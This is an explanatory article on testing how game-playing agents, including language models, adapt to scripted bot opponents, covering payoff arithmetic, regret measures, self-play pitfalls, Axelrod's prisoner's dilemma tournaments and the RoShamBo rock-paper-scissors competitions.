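# Testing adaptation with scripted bot opponents in competitive and mixed-motive games

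## What a test against scripted bots measures

Poker programs, bidding agents and language models all face players whose habits they do not know in advance. To test whether an agent can learn those habits during play and adapt to them, evaluators match it against scripted bots, small programs that each follow a fixed rule known to the evaluator but not to the agent. The method goes back at least to the prisoner's dilemma tournaments of 1980, and in 2026 researchers use it on large language models.

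### Games, payoffs and policies

In game theory, a game is a situation in which each player picks an action and each player's reward, or payoff, depends on what everyone picked. In rock-paper-scissors, a win has a payoff of 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1. A repeated game is the same game played many times by the same players, such as 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors. *Multiagent Learning Paradigms*, by Tuyls and Stone, points out that a game played once gives players no chance to learn from earlier rounds. Learning in a repeated game depends on the other player's past actions helping to predict its future ones.

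A policy is a rule that determines a player's next action, or the probability of each possible action, from what the player has observed. In rock-paper-scissors, "always play rock" is a policy, and so is "play whatever would have beaten the opponent's last move".

In a competitive game, such as rock-paper-scissors, one player's gain is the other's loss. In a mixed-motive game, the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In Tuyls and Stone's version, each player earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator earns 0. Mixed motives are the normal case. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, a 2020 survey, reports that the vast majority of games in a standard catalogue of two-player games give the players some common interest,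 although machine-learning research had concentrated on purely competitive games.

The best response to an opponent is the policy that earns the most against it. If the opponent always plays rock, the best response is to always play paper. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own policy. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is for both players to choose at random with equal probabilities, and in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, it is for both to defect. Exploitability is how much an agent loses to the opponent best able to beat it. An agent that always plays rock loses one point per round to an opponent that always plays paper, while an agent that chooses at random with equal probabilities loses nothing on average to any opponent. In larger games, nobody can search every possible opponent, so researchers train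 a program to beat the agent and record how much it wins, as in *Approximate exploitability* (2020).

Being hard to exploit and being good at exploiting others are separate abilities. In rock-paper-scissors, a player that chooses uniformly at random cannot lose on average, but it averages exactly 0 even against a bot that plays rock a thousand times in a row. *Approximate exploitability* reports a less extreme case, in which a near-equilibrium player built with an equilibrium-finding algorithm took only 30% of the available reward against an opponent with known weaknesses.

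### How the test runs

The evaluator draws the agent's opponent from a set of bots called the bot population, usually with equal probability. The evaluator tells the agent the rules of the game but not which bot it faces. The two play a fixed number of rounds, often a hundred or a thousand, and the agent sees the bot's move after each one. The evaluator adds up the agent's payoffs, clears both players' memory, and repeats the process with another bot. The overall score is the average across the population. Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues (2023) ran such a test with forty-three bots in *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors* and call this average the population return.

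Hiding the bot's identity makes this a test of online adaptation, meaning a change of play during an encounter in response to the opponent's behavior. An agent that knew which bot it faced could look up a prepared counter-strategy. Designers who knew the bots in advance could also build counter-strategies into the agent. Some evaluators therefore use held-out bots, which neither the agent nor its designers see before the test.

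How hard the agent's job is depends on what kind of rule the bot follows.

Some bots ignore what the other player does, such as one that always plays rock or one that rotates through rock, paper and scissors in order. The agent can't influence these bots' moves, so its only task is to predict them. An agent that only counts how often each action is played will find nothing to exploit in the rotating bot, which plays each action a third of the time, even though every move is predictable.

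Reactive bots respond to the other player by a fixed rule. The best-known example is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round of the prisoner's dilemma and then copies the other player's last move. Against a reactive bot, the agent has to plan as well as predict, because its move in one round affects the bot's move in the next.

Other bots run a fixed learning procedure, such as Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of what each action has earned and favours the best. *Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026) includes a Q-learning bot in a hide-and-seek game for language models, along with a series of bots that reason about the other player. The lowest-level bot learns how often the agent picks each action, the next treats the agent as a learner of that lowest type, and so on up. A learning bot's behaviour changes during the match, so the agent's early observations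 become outdated. However, its learning procedure does not change and it begins each match from the same starting point, so in that sense its policy is as fixed as that of always-rock.

Researchers classify opponents in different ways. In their survey *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, Albrecht and Stone (2017) reserve "fixed" for agents that do not learn, and count learners as agents with changing behaviour. In *Model-Based Opponent Modeling*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2021) also separate opponents with a fixed policy from learners, then divide the learners into naive ones and ones that reason about the other side.

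### A worked example

Suppose the population has three bots: always-rock, always-paper and always-scissors. The evaluator picks one with equal probability, and the agent plays 100 rounds against it.

An agent that does not adapt scores 0 on average. In each round, its move beats one of the three bots, ties with another and loses to the third, for an average of (1 + 0 − 1)/3 = 0. This holds whether the agent always plays rock, plays at random or follows any other sequence fixed in advance. An agent that identifies the bot from the bot's first move also averages 0 in the opening round, but it wins the remaining 99, for a score of about 99. With this population, a high score is evidence of adaptation because there is no other way to get one.

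Suppose instead that two thirds of the bots play rock and one sixth each play paper and scissors. Always-paper beats the rock bots, ties with the paper bots and loses to the scissors bots. Without inferring anything, it earns an average of 2/3 × 1 + 1/6 × 0 + 1/6 × (−1) = 0.5 per round, or 50 over the match.

| Average score over 100 rounds | Equal thirds | Two thirds rock |
|---|---|---|
| Always rock | 0 | 0 |
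| Always paper | 0 | 50 |
| Always scissors | 0 | −50 |
| Uniformly random | 0 | 0 |
| Identifies the bot after one round | 99 | 99.5 |
| Knows the bot's rule from the start | 100 | 100 |

(The 99.5 assumes that the agent opens with paper, its best first move.)

A score of 60 therefore means different things in the two populations. In the population split into equal thirds, the agent has covered 60% of the distance between the best non-adaptive policy and a player who knows the rule. In the rock-heavy population, it has covered only (60 − 50)/(100 − 50), or 20%. The evaluator needs the best non-adaptive policy's score to tell how much of the agent's score came from a fixed strategy that suits the population, which an agent can easily learn by training against a similar mix. The evaluator also needs the informed player's score to tell how much the agent could have won.

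Even a score well above the non-adaptive baseline does not show how the agent adapted. For example, an agent could repeat its last action after a win and otherwise move to the next in the order rock, paper, scissors. Starting from rock, it would score 99 against always-rock, 97 against always-paper and 100 against always-scissors, an average of 98.7. That is nearly as high as the score of the agent that identifies its opponent, but this agent responds only to its own results and has no opponent model, meaning an estimate of the opponent's policy.

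Xie and colleagues compared how well a model played with how accurately it forecast its opponent's moves. In their game, a seeker earns 1 for matching the opponent's choice between two actions and loses 1 otherwise, and a hider earns the reverse. After they fine-tuned a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, on labelled moves, it played better in both roles against one of the reasoning bots. They then took six recorded matches and compared the model's probabilities for the opponent's next action with the bot's true probabilities. The mean squared error was 0.131, compared with 0.052 for a constant guess of one half. Six matches is a small sample, but an agent can choose well in this game even when its forecasts are badly off, because every forecast on the correct side of one half leads to the same move. For this reason, Xie and colleagues score forecasts separately from payoffs.

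### Baselines when the bot reacts

If a bot ignores the other player, the evaluator can easily compute the non-adaptive baseline after the game by working out what each fixed action would have earned against the bot's recorded moves. This method doesn't work for a reactive bot, because the bot would have made different moves against a different agent.

In 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against tit-for-tat, an agent that always defects earns 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other 99, for a total of 104. The bot cooperates once and then defects 99 times. If those moves are treated as fixed, no single action repeated every round does better than defection, so the agent seems to have made no mistake. But if the agent had always cooperated, the bot would have cooperated too, and the agent would have earned 300. Treating the bot's moves as fixed is equally wrong in the other direction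 when the agent always cooperates. The bot then cooperates 100 times, and constant defection would seem to earn 500 against those moves, when it would actually earn 104 against the bot.

The theory of online learning has names for the two calculations. Write u_t(a_1, …, a_t) for the payoff in round t, which may depend on all of the agent's actions so far. Then:

external regret = max over a of Σ u_t(a_1, …, a_{t−1}, a) − Σ u_t(a_1, …, a_t)

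policy regret = max over a of Σ u_t(a, …, a) − Σ u_t(a_1, …, a_t)

External regret replaces the agent's action with the alternative one round at a time and leaves the history unchanged. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (2012), which introduced policy regret, describes this as a peculiar situation in which the opponent reacts to one sequence of moves while the player secretly makes another. Policy regret compares the agent with a player who used action a in every round and faced the opponent's responses to it. For the constant defector above, external regret is 0 and policy regret is 196. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) proved that against some reactive opponents, any play that does well by one measure must do badly by the other. The evaluator of a bot test therefore has to run the non-adaptive policies against the bots rather than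 calculate their scores from the agent's own matches.

Agents can make the same mistake as evaluators. In *Survey of Self-Play in Reinforcement Learning*, DiGiovanni and Zell (2021) describe a learner that plays the prisoner's dilemma against a copying opponent and wrongly models the opponent as stationary, meaning that the opponent's action probabilities do not depend on past play. Under that model defection is always best, so the learner defects and earns 1 per round, when it could have earned 3 by cooperating.

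The informed player's score is also a less reliable benchmark when bots react to the agent's moves. Suppose half the bots always cooperate, and the other half cooperate until the agent first defects, then defect for the rest of the match. A player who knows each bot's rule scores 500 against the unconditional cooperators and 302 against the others, by cooperating for 99 rounds and defecting in the last, for an average of 401. An agent without this knowledge can tell the bots apart only by defecting, which permanently ends cooperation with the second kind. Whenever it first defects, it can average at most 302, the same as by defecting in every round. Adaptation therefore does not improve the score in this population, and the 99-point gap between 302 and 401 measures the value of knowing the bots' rules in advance. The informed player's score is an upper bound that sometimes no agent without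 that knowledge can reach.

### How self-play benchmarks differ

Self-play means training or testing an agent against copies or earlier versions of itself, as when a chess program improves by playing its earlier versions. Unlike a self-play opponent, which changes whenever the agent does during training, a scripted bot is written separately from the agent and keeps the same rule.

DiGiovanni and Zell treat self-play as a test of compatibility, meaning whether an algorithm does well when everyone uses it. They distinguish it from "targeted optimality", which requires an agent to earn nearly as much as a best response would against any opponent in a chosen class, and from safety, a guaranteed minimum payoff against any opponent. A bot test comes close to measuring targeted optimality, with the bot population as the class. In *AWESOME*, Conitzer and Sandholm hold that a satisfactory learner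 should play optimally against stationary opponents and reach a Nash equilibrium against itself, though an algorithm can easily do one without the other.

What a high self-play score means depends on the game. In a competitive game, two identical copies split the wins evenly regardless of skill, so the only informative result is a win over an earlier version, which shows improvement relative to the agent's own past. In a mixed-motive game, a high score means that the copies cooperate with each other. *VS-Bench* (Xu, Xu et al., 2025), a set of games for models that read images, uses self-play to score all three of its mixed-motive games and some purely cooperative ones. In one of the mixed-motive games, Coin Dilemma, a red and a blue player pick up coins. A player gains 1 point for taking any coin, but if it was the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. Two copies do best if each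 leaves the other's coins alone. On a scale where random play is 0 and that restrained policy is 100, the open-weight model InternVL3-78B scored 5.0 and OpenAI's o3 scored −0.4, although o3 was better at collecting coins. It was also greedier. The ranking makes sense as a measure of what happens when everyone runs the same model, but it cannot show how either model would cope with a bot that grabs every coin in reach. Against that bot, the restrained policy would lose 2 points per stolen coin and gain nothing from its restraint.

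Self-play can also hide a decline. In *Territory Paint Wars*, Singh (2026) trained two agents against each other to compete for tiles on a ten-by-ten grid, and periodically tested one of them against a fixed opponent that moved at random. The agent's win rate against the random player fell from 73.5% after 8,000 games to 21.6% after 12,000. Its win rate against its training partner stayed near 50% throughout, because the two had specialised in countering each other at the same pace. The collapse comes from a single training run. Singh repaired it by substituting the random player for the partner in a fifth of the training games, which brought the average win rate against the random player to 77.1% over ten runs. Because the agent had now trained against the random player, that result is weak evidence of how it would fare against other opponents.

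Self-play seems to do more harm in games where the opponent's strategy matters more. In *PillagerBench* (2025), a benchmark of team contests in Minecraft, a language-model agent played twenty games in a row against an identical copy and applied what it had learned in matches against the built-in opponents. In a contest where the other team's strategy made a large difference, its average result fell from 3 points ahead to 5.2 behind. In another, where the teams mostly left each other alone, it improved from 8 points behind to 1.8 behind after fifteen games. A similar problem occurs in cooperative games, where agents trained by self-play can develop private conventions that other partners don't share. *Evaluating the Rainbow DQN Agent in Hanabi with Unseen Partners* (2020) paired self-play agents with rule-based partners in the card game Hanabi. The most successful self-play agent averaged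 4.67 points with these partners, which scored 10.39 among themselves.

An agent can score well on a bot test by learning to beat that bot and nothing else. In *Learning to Play Air Hockey with Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an agent that trained only against one baseline opponent beat it by an average of 14.5 to 0.1, but lost to an agent trained with self-play by 14.3 to 0.7. A high score against a few bots also doesn't guarantee success against a determined opponent. Even very strong Go programs have lost to styles of play they had not encountered. A test also can't measure adaptation if the bot has no weakness to discover. For simplified poker, Xu and colleagues use a fixed opponent of this kind, which plays a Nash equilibrium, so the most an agent can do is avoid errors.

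### Why a fixed opponent makes the test repeatable

If the opponents improve while the agent does, its score reflects both changes. *Evolving in the Agent Jungle via History-Informed Opponent Awareness* (2026) addresses this problem in auctions where several language-model agents revise their strategies at once. A real improvement can look like a failure because the rivals also got better, and a revision that only exploits the rivals' temporary habits can look like progress. The paper therefore holds the set of opponents fixed while judging each revision.

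Fixing the opponents also simplifies the problem mathematically. In *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) note that players with fixed policies become part of the environment, leaving a smaller game among the others. An agent tested against one bot therefore faces a single-player problem, much like a maze whose layout it has to discover. Anyone with the bots' code can set the same problem again, so evaluators can compare an agent from this year with one from five years ago, or rerun a disputed result. They can't do this with human opponents, who learn and tire, or with self-play, where each agent faces a different opponent. Lanctot and colleagues recommend replicable bot populations over both for this reason.

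A test against scripted bots can be repeated, but its results still vary by chance because many bots and agents choose partly at random. *ShuttleArena* (2026), a simulated badminton environment, scores saved versions of its players against a fixed pool over 200 rallies per pairing. With that many rallies, a win rate near 50% has an uncertainty of about 7 percentage points either way. Halving the uncertainty takes four times as many rallies.

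## Axelrod's prisoner's dilemma tournaments

In 1979 Robert Axelrod, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, invited game theorists to submit computer programs for playing the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and matched the programs against one another. He then held a larger tournament, and published the results of both in 1980. The same short program, tit-for-tat, won both times. Axelrod wanted to compare strategies and learn how to play the game well, not to test whether an agent could adapt to an unknown opponent. But every entry was a fixed program, and researchers have since collected these entries and many later ones into a set of scripted bots that anyone can use for such a test.

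### Entries, rounds and scoring

For the first tournament, described in *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Axelrod (1980) recruited mainly experts in game theory. Fourteen programs entered. Each played 200 rounds against every other entry, against a copy of itself, and against a program that cooperated or defected at random with equal probability. The payoffs were the same 5, 3, 1 and 0 as in the earlier examples, so two programs that cooperated throughout would score 600 each, and two that defected throughout would score 200 each. Axelrod ranked the entries by their total points over all 15 matches, so outscoring an opponent earned no extra credit.

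Entrants knew that a match would last exactly 200 rounds, so they had a reason to defect at the end, when the other player had no time to respond. A program by Nicolaus Tideman and Paula Chieruzzi outscored tit-for-tat by 600 to 595. A program gets this result against tit-for-tat if it cooperates for 198 rounds and then defects twice.

To remove this opening, Axelrod announced for the second tournament that each round would have a 0.346% chance of being the last, which gives a median length of 200. In practice he drew five match lengths in advance and used them for every pair. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, take the lengths to be 63, 77, 151, 156 and 308 rounds. They inferred the 156 from the average because Axelrod's paper lists only the other four. Axelrod (1980), in *More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's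 Dilemma*, reports that the 62 entrants could use the results of the first tournament when designing their programs. Adding the random program brought the field to 63.

Axelrod's tournaments scored each entry by its average over a set of fixed opponents, as a modern bot test does. But every opponent was also a contestant, so the entrants together chose the population, whereas the opponents in a bot test are there only to measure the agent.

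### The classic strategies

Writers on the prisoner's dilemma usually call a policy a strategy. Five simple ones turn up again and again in later work:

- Always cooperate.
- Always defect.
- Tit-for-tat, described earlier, copies the other player's previous move.
- Grim trigger cooperates until the other player defects, and then defects for the rest of the match.
- Win-stay, lose-shift repeats its last move if that move earned 3 or 5, and switches if it earned 0 or 1. In effect, it cooperates whenever both players made the same move in the previous round.

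Tit-for-tat, win-stay lose-shift and grim trigger are reactive bots. None of the five bots needs more than a few lines of code. The surviving Fortran version of tit-for-tat, which Anatol Rapoport entered in both tournaments, returns the opponent's last move.

### Why tit-for-tat won

In *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), Axelrod attributed tit-for-tat's success to four properties. It is nice, in that it never defects first. It retaliates, which discourages the other player from continuing to defect. It forgives, because it cooperates again as soon as the other player does. And it is clear, so the other player can work out what it is doing and see that cooperating is worthwhile. Clarity can help only against opponents that can detect a pattern and respond to it.

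*Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015) reprints the first tournament's full score table, which shows where the points came from. (The first author is Amnon Rapoport, not Anatol.) The top eight programs were all nice. They earned about 600 points per match against each other, so those matches did little to separate their totals. Most of the difference came from their matches against two lower-ranked programs, by Jim Graaskamp and Leslie Downing, which Axelrod called kingmakers. James Friedman's entry, grim trigger, came seventh.

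| Points in 200 rounds against | Tit-for-tat | Tideman and Chieruzzi | Grim trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graaskamp's program | 597 | 310 | 307 |
| Downing's program | 597 | 601 | 207 |
| The random program | 441 | 573 | 598 |
| Average over all 15 opponents | 504 | 500 | 473 |

Grim trigger scored 207 points against Downing's program, which means that both defected for nearly the whole match. Tit-for-tat, which can return to cooperation, scored almost three times as much against the same opponent. This supports Axelrod's point about forgiveness, but tit-for-tat won the tournament narrowly. Without the matches against Graaskamp's program, Tideman and Chieruzzi's program would have won with an average of 514 to tit-for-tat's 498.

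Tit-for-tat responds to the other player's moves, but it applies the same rule to everyone and never estimates what kind of opponent it has. This lowered its score against the random program, whose moves do not depend on the other player's. The best response to that program is to defect every time, for an average of 3 points per round, or 600 in all. Tit-for-tat kept copying the random moves and earned 441. Grim trigger came close to 600 by accident, because a random player soon defects and sets off permanent defection. Against a bot that always cooperates, tit-for-tat would earn 600, while constant defection would earn 1,000. The tournaments rewarded a good general-purpose rule, so a high score in them is not evidence that a program models its opponents.

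Tit-for-tat's victory also depended on Axelrod's scoring. It defects only in reply to a defection, so it can never finish a match ahead of its opponent. If Axelrod had counted matches won, it would have come last with none. Rapoport and colleagues also tried a two-stage format, in which the 15 programs split into three groups of five and the group winners play a final, and they tested all 756,756 ways of forming the groups. Tit-for-tat won 11% of these tournaments, behind Tideman and Chieruzzi's program with 30% and one by Stein and Anatol Rapoport with 25%. It reached the final more often than any other program, but the finalists were usually all nice programs, and it had no kingmakers to help it there.

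### From tournament entries to test opponents

For decades, people who invented a strategy for the prisoner's dilemma tended to test it against opponents they chose themselves, and often described it too loosely for others to rebuild. *An open framework for the reproducible study of the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (Knight, Campbell and colleagues, 2016) introduced the Axelrod Python library to fix this. The library is a free collection of strategies in working code, with tools for running matches and tournaments. Anyone may contribute a strategy if they include a test confirming that it behaves as described. The library held 135 strategies in 2016 and now holds over 230, according to *Welcome to the documentation for the Axelrod Python library* (Axelrod-Python).

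An evaluator can therefore use a ready-made bot population, choose whether to add noise (a small chance that a move flips by mistake), and publish the exact list of opponents. Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, matched language models against 240 such strategies. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, used the library to test strategies written by language models against 11 written by people.

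The code from Axelrod's first tournament is lost. The Fortran programs entered in the second survive, but the code that ran that tournament does not. Each program is a function that receives the opponent's last move, the round number, both players' scores, a random number and its own last move, and returns 0 to cooperate or 1 to defect. Knight and colleagues made these functions callable from the Python library for their 2025 rerun, changing as little as possible, so a modern agent can play against the original entries.

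The surviving code for Danny Champion's program, which came second in 1980, has a bug that matters to anyone who builds such a test. The program counts how often its opponent has cooperated but does not reset the count when a new match begins. It could therefore carry information from one opponent to the next, and its behaviour would depend on the order of the matches. With the count reset, the program finished 12th. It is unclear whether the bug affected the original result, since Axelrod may have run each match separately.

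Axelrod found that an entry's scores against five of the programs predicted its average score over the whole field, accounting for 97.9% of the variation between entries. Knight and colleagues got 95.7% when they repeated the fit with the same five programs. A few well-chosen bots can evidently substitute for a much larger population, but these five were picked to predict results in this particular field and might do much worse in another.

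### Tit-for-tat in other populations

Many of the 63 programs in Axelrod's second tournament choose their moves partly at random, but he ran the tournament only once. Knight and colleagues ran it 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won 63% of the runs, and a program by Otto Borufsen, which came third in 1980, won 31%. With different random numbers, Borufsen's program could easily have won the original tournament.

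Tit-for-tat usually still won when only a few new strategies were added. Knight and colleagues tried every way of adding one, two, three or four of 209 other strategies from the library, and tit-for-tat won 85%, 72%, 61% and 75% of the resulting tournaments respectively. When they added the strategies from a 2012 tournament by Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin, tit-for-tat came fourth. When they added all 209, for a field of 272, it finished below 16th place, which went to Borufsen's program, the highest-ranked of the original entries.

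Noise also hurts tit-for-tat. If one of two cooperating tit-for-tat players defects by mistake, the other copies the defection in the next round, and they then take turns defecting until another mistake breaks the cycle. During the cycle, each averages 2.5 points per round, down from 3. Generous tit-for-tat, a later variant, escapes by forgiving some defections at random; with Axelrod's payoffs, it forgives one in three. In the second tournament's field, with a 1% chance of error per move, Borufsen's program, which has its own way of breaking such cycles, came tenth, ahead of tit-for-tat. Knight and colleagues acknowledge that this is a little unfair to the entrants, who would have written different programs had they known about the noise.

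Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024) ran the largest study, *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma strategies*. They drew about 11,400 random fields of between 3 and 195 strategies from the library and ran four tournaments with each field: a standard one, one with noise, one with matches of random length, and one with both. Tit-for-tat is not among the 15 best strategies for any of the four types. An earlier version of the work, *A meta analysis of tournaments and an evaluation of performance* (Glynatsi and Knight, 2020), gives tit-for-tat's median rank on a scale from 0 for first place to 1 for last. Over 5,114 standard tournaments it was 0.34, equivalent to about 35th in a field of 101. The best strategy had a median of 0.007.

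That comparison somewhat overstates the leaders' strength. Ten of the top 15 strategies in standard tournaments come from the project behind *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2017), which trained them against opponents from the same library. They are lookup tables, small neural networks and similar rules with adjustable settings. Because the fields were random, these strategies had to do well in mixtures that nobody had tuned them for, but they had already trained against many of the individual opponents. Their lead is good evidence that tit-for-tat can be beaten, but much weaker evidence of how they would perform against bots held out of training.

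Tit-for-tat did so well in 1980 partly because it copies its opponents, which automatically brings its cooperation rate close to the average in its field. Glynatsi and colleagues found that winners in most types of tournament tend to cooperate at about that rate. The second tournament also suited cooperative programs. Its players cooperated 75% of the time, compared with 63% in the field of 272, perhaps because many entrants had read about tit-for-tat's first win and designed programs to cooperate with it.

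Glynatsi and colleagues keep Axelrod's advice to reciprocate but drop his warnings against being envious or too clever. The best strategies in their tournaments seem to exploit weak opponents while cooperating with strong ones, which requires telling the two apart.

### What it costs to identify an opponent

Borufsen's program mostly plays like tit-for-tat, but every 25 rounds it checks how often the other player has cooperated, and it switches to defection if the opponent appears random or defects most of the time. It can identify such opponents from their moves alone, because they defect whether or not anyone provokes them.

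Programs can also recognise each other if their designers arrange it in advance. In a 2004 anniversary tournament, a team from Southampton University submitted 60 programs that did this and colluded to raise the score of one of them. The team's programs took the top three places. An agent facing undisclosed bots cannot rely on such an arrangement.

The main difficulty is identifying opponents that cooperate. In the rock-paper-scissors example, the bot's first move was enough to identify it. In the prisoner's dilemma, always cooperate, tit-for-tat and grim trigger all cooperate in every round against an agent that always cooperates, so the agent can't tell them apart. As in the earlier example with two kinds of cooperating bot, the agent has to defect to find out which one it is playing, and grim trigger never cooperates again after a defection.

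In an 11-round match, an agent that cooperates throughout earns 33 points against any of these three bots. A probing agent instead defects in round 1, then cooperates in round 2 and observes whether the bot retaliates. If the bot does not retaliate, the agent defects from round 3 on. If it does, the agent cooperates again in round 3. The agent then defects for the rest of the match if the bot also defected in round 3, and otherwise keeps cooperating.

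| Bot | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Rounds 4–11 | Total | Change from 33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 5 | 3 | 5 | 8 × 5 = 40 | 53 | +20 |
| Tit-for-tat | 5 | 0 | 3 | 8 × 3 = 24 | 32 | −1 |
| Grim trigger | 5 | 0 | 0 | 8 × 1 = 8 | 13 | −20 |

The probe identifies all three bots correctly, but whether it pays depends on how common each one is. If a share p of the population always cooperates, a share q plays tit-for-tat and a share r plays grim trigger, the average change in score is

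20p − q − 20r

If the three strategies are equally common, probing loses an average of a third of a point per match. If half the bots always cooperate and a quarter play each of the other strategies, it gains an average of 4.75. With no grim triggers, probing raises the average score if more than one bot in 21 always cooperates. In a match of n rounds, the 20 points gained against an unconditional cooperator or lost to a grim trigger become 2(n − 1), while the loss to tit-for-tat stays at 1. Over 200 rounds, that gain or loss is 398 points, so the decision to probe depends almost entirely on whether unconditional cooperators outnumber grim triggers.

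The agent usually has no way to find that out. Without memory of earlier matches, it must rely on its initial assumptions. Two agents that are equally good at interpreting a bot's response can get very different scores because one expects more grim triggers than the other. An agent that cooperates with an unconditional cooperator for the whole match gets the same score whether it failed to notice an opportunity or reasonably decided not to risk looking for one.

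An agent can also do slightly better than steady cooperation without identifying the bot. If it knows the match has 11 rounds, it can cooperate in the first ten and defect in the last, earning 35 points against all three bots. Compared with this strategy, probing and also defecting in the last round gains 18 points against always cooperate, loses 1 against tit-for-tat and loses 22 against grim trigger. An evaluator can prevent this last-round defection by hiding the match length, as Axelrod did in his second tournament.

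A probe can also mislead if the population contains a bot it was not designed for. Suppose the bot plays win-stay, lose-shift and opens with cooperation. It responds to the agent's defection by defecting in round 2, and since this earns it 5, it defects again in round 3. The agent cannot distinguish this from grim trigger, so it defects for the rest of the match and ends with 29. If the agent had also defected in round 2, both players would have earned 1, the bot would have switched back to cooperation, and the agent could have cooperated from round 3 on for a total of 33. Identifying the bot this way would have lost the agent no points, but the agent would have had to know that a second defection can restore cooperation.

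Several of the library's strategies probe in a similar way. Prober defects once and then cooperates twice. If the opponent cooperated in the second and third rounds, Prober defects for the rest of the game; otherwise it plays tit-for-tat. It would score 51, 32 and 13 against the three bots in the table. According to Axelrod-Python's *Overview of past Tournaments*, Prober came 15th of 19 by average score in Stewart and Plotkin's tournament, and a version that decides after two rounds came 17th. But Hard Prober, which opens with two defections, came fifth.

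## Forty-three programs that play rock-paper-scissors

In the prisoner's dilemma, tit-for-tat can do well without identifying its opponent. Rock-paper-scissors has no comparable rule, and a player can average well above zero against varied opponents only by predicting what each will do next. Two programming competitions, in 1999 and 2000, produced many programs that try to do this. In 2023, Lanctot and colleagues used 43 of them as a bot population for testing learning agents.

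### The competitions of 1999 and 2000

Darse Billings, a researcher at the University of Alberta, organised both competitions, which ICGA's *Roshambo* (another name for the game) dates to September 1999 and July 2000. Each entrant wrote a function in C that chose each move using the record of both players' earlier moves. A match lasted 1,000 rounds. In *RoShamBo Programming Competition*, a newsgroup thread about the rules, Billings (1999) told entrants that opponents would be anonymous and that programs should remember nothing from earlier matches, two conditions that also apply in a modern bot test.

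Billings entered deliberately weak programs in the contest and told entrants to expect them. He refused to accept a program that simply played at random, and said it would finish in the middle anyway because it could not exploit the weak programs. He called random play "optimal" because nobody can beat it on average, but a contestant needed "maximal" play, which exploits an opponent's weaknesses at the risk of losing to one that guesses better. Before the contest, Tim Dierks submitted a program that beat even the random player in every round by working out the state of the computer's random number generator. Billings named it the winner of an unofficial class and kept it out of the real event.

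Some people in the thread doubted that the contest could measure skill. Randolph Jones argued that any program that isn't random must be predictable to some opponent, so the result would depend on who happened to enter. Billings replied that the strongest programs were objectively stronger and that the exact set of entrants would matter little. David desJardins asked why, if that was so, stupid programs should be added for the others to pick on.

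According to the results page that Boing Boing (2002) quoted, Billings ran the open tournament 25 times, and Dan Egnor's program Iocaine Powder won every time, so the random numbers didn't decide the winner. But all 25 runs had the same entrants, so we can't tell from them what would have happened with others.

The open tournament ranked programs by total margin, so beating a weak program by 900 points helped far more than beating a strong one by 20. A second ranking, called "Best of the Best", counted matches won. Bédard-Couture and Kharma report in *Playing Iterated Rock-Paper-Scissors with an Evolutionary Algorithm* that a margin of 50 points or less counted as a tie. Two random players finish more than 50 points apart in only about one match in twenty, so this rule removes most lucky wins. Iocaine Powder came first in both rankings.

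Entrants in the second competition could study Iocaine Powder's code and practise against the earlier winners. Most of the new programs borrowed from that code, but Iocaine Powder still came third, and Andrzej Nagorko's Greenberg won. An online successor, RPS Contest, has run since 2011 with the same 1,000-round matches. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the top entries win 80% to 90% of their matches, while a random player wins about half. When Bédard-Couture and Kharma examined the site's leaderboard, a program very similar to Iocaine Powder ranked second.

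### How the programs choose a move

The 43 programs consist of 25 competition entries and 18 of the simpler bots that Billings used to fill out the field. All are now in OpenSpiel, a free library of games for research.

The simplest programs ignore the other player. One always plays rock, one rotates through the three moves, and one plays scissors 60% of the time and each of the other moves 20%. Another converts the digits of pi into moves. Anyone who recognises the sequence can predict every move, but a program that looks for repeated patterns will find almost nothing.

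Other simple bots react to earlier moves. Copybot plays whatever would have beaten the opponent's last move. If the opponent has just played rock, Copybot plays paper, and the opponent can win with scissors. Freqbot2 plays to beat the opponent's most frequent move. Flatbot3 tries to use all three moves equally often. According to Bozsolik's *Opponent Modelling in RoShamBo*, it picks its least-used move 80% of the time. Antiflatbot is designed to exploit Flatbot3, but it loses heavily to most of the other bots and came last of the 43 by average score.

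The competition entries generally keep statistics on the match. Several use Markov models, which estimate how likely each move is to follow the most recent moves. Others keep a set of simple policies and switch to whichever has been scoring highest.

Iocaine Powder combines this kind of switching with second-guessing. It starts from a predictor, meaning any method that forecasts a player's next move. Simply countering the forecast is dangerous, because an opponent that knows the method can anticipate the counter. Iocaine Powder therefore derives six possible replies from each predictor. The first three come from a forecast of the opponent's move, and the other three come from running the same predictor on Iocaine Powder's own moves, in case the opponent is doing that. Suppose the forecast is rock each time:

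| Forecast | Assumption about the opponent | Opponent's move | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent plays rock | It plays as forecast | Rock | Paper |
| Opponent plays rock | It expects paper and counters it | Scissors | Rock |
| Opponent plays rock | It expects rock and counters it | Paper | Scissors |
| Iocaine Powder plays rock | It counters the rock | Paper | Scissors |
| Iocaine Powder plays rock | It expects scissors and counters it | Rock | Paper |
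| Iocaine Powder plays rock | It expects paper and counters it | Scissors | Rock |

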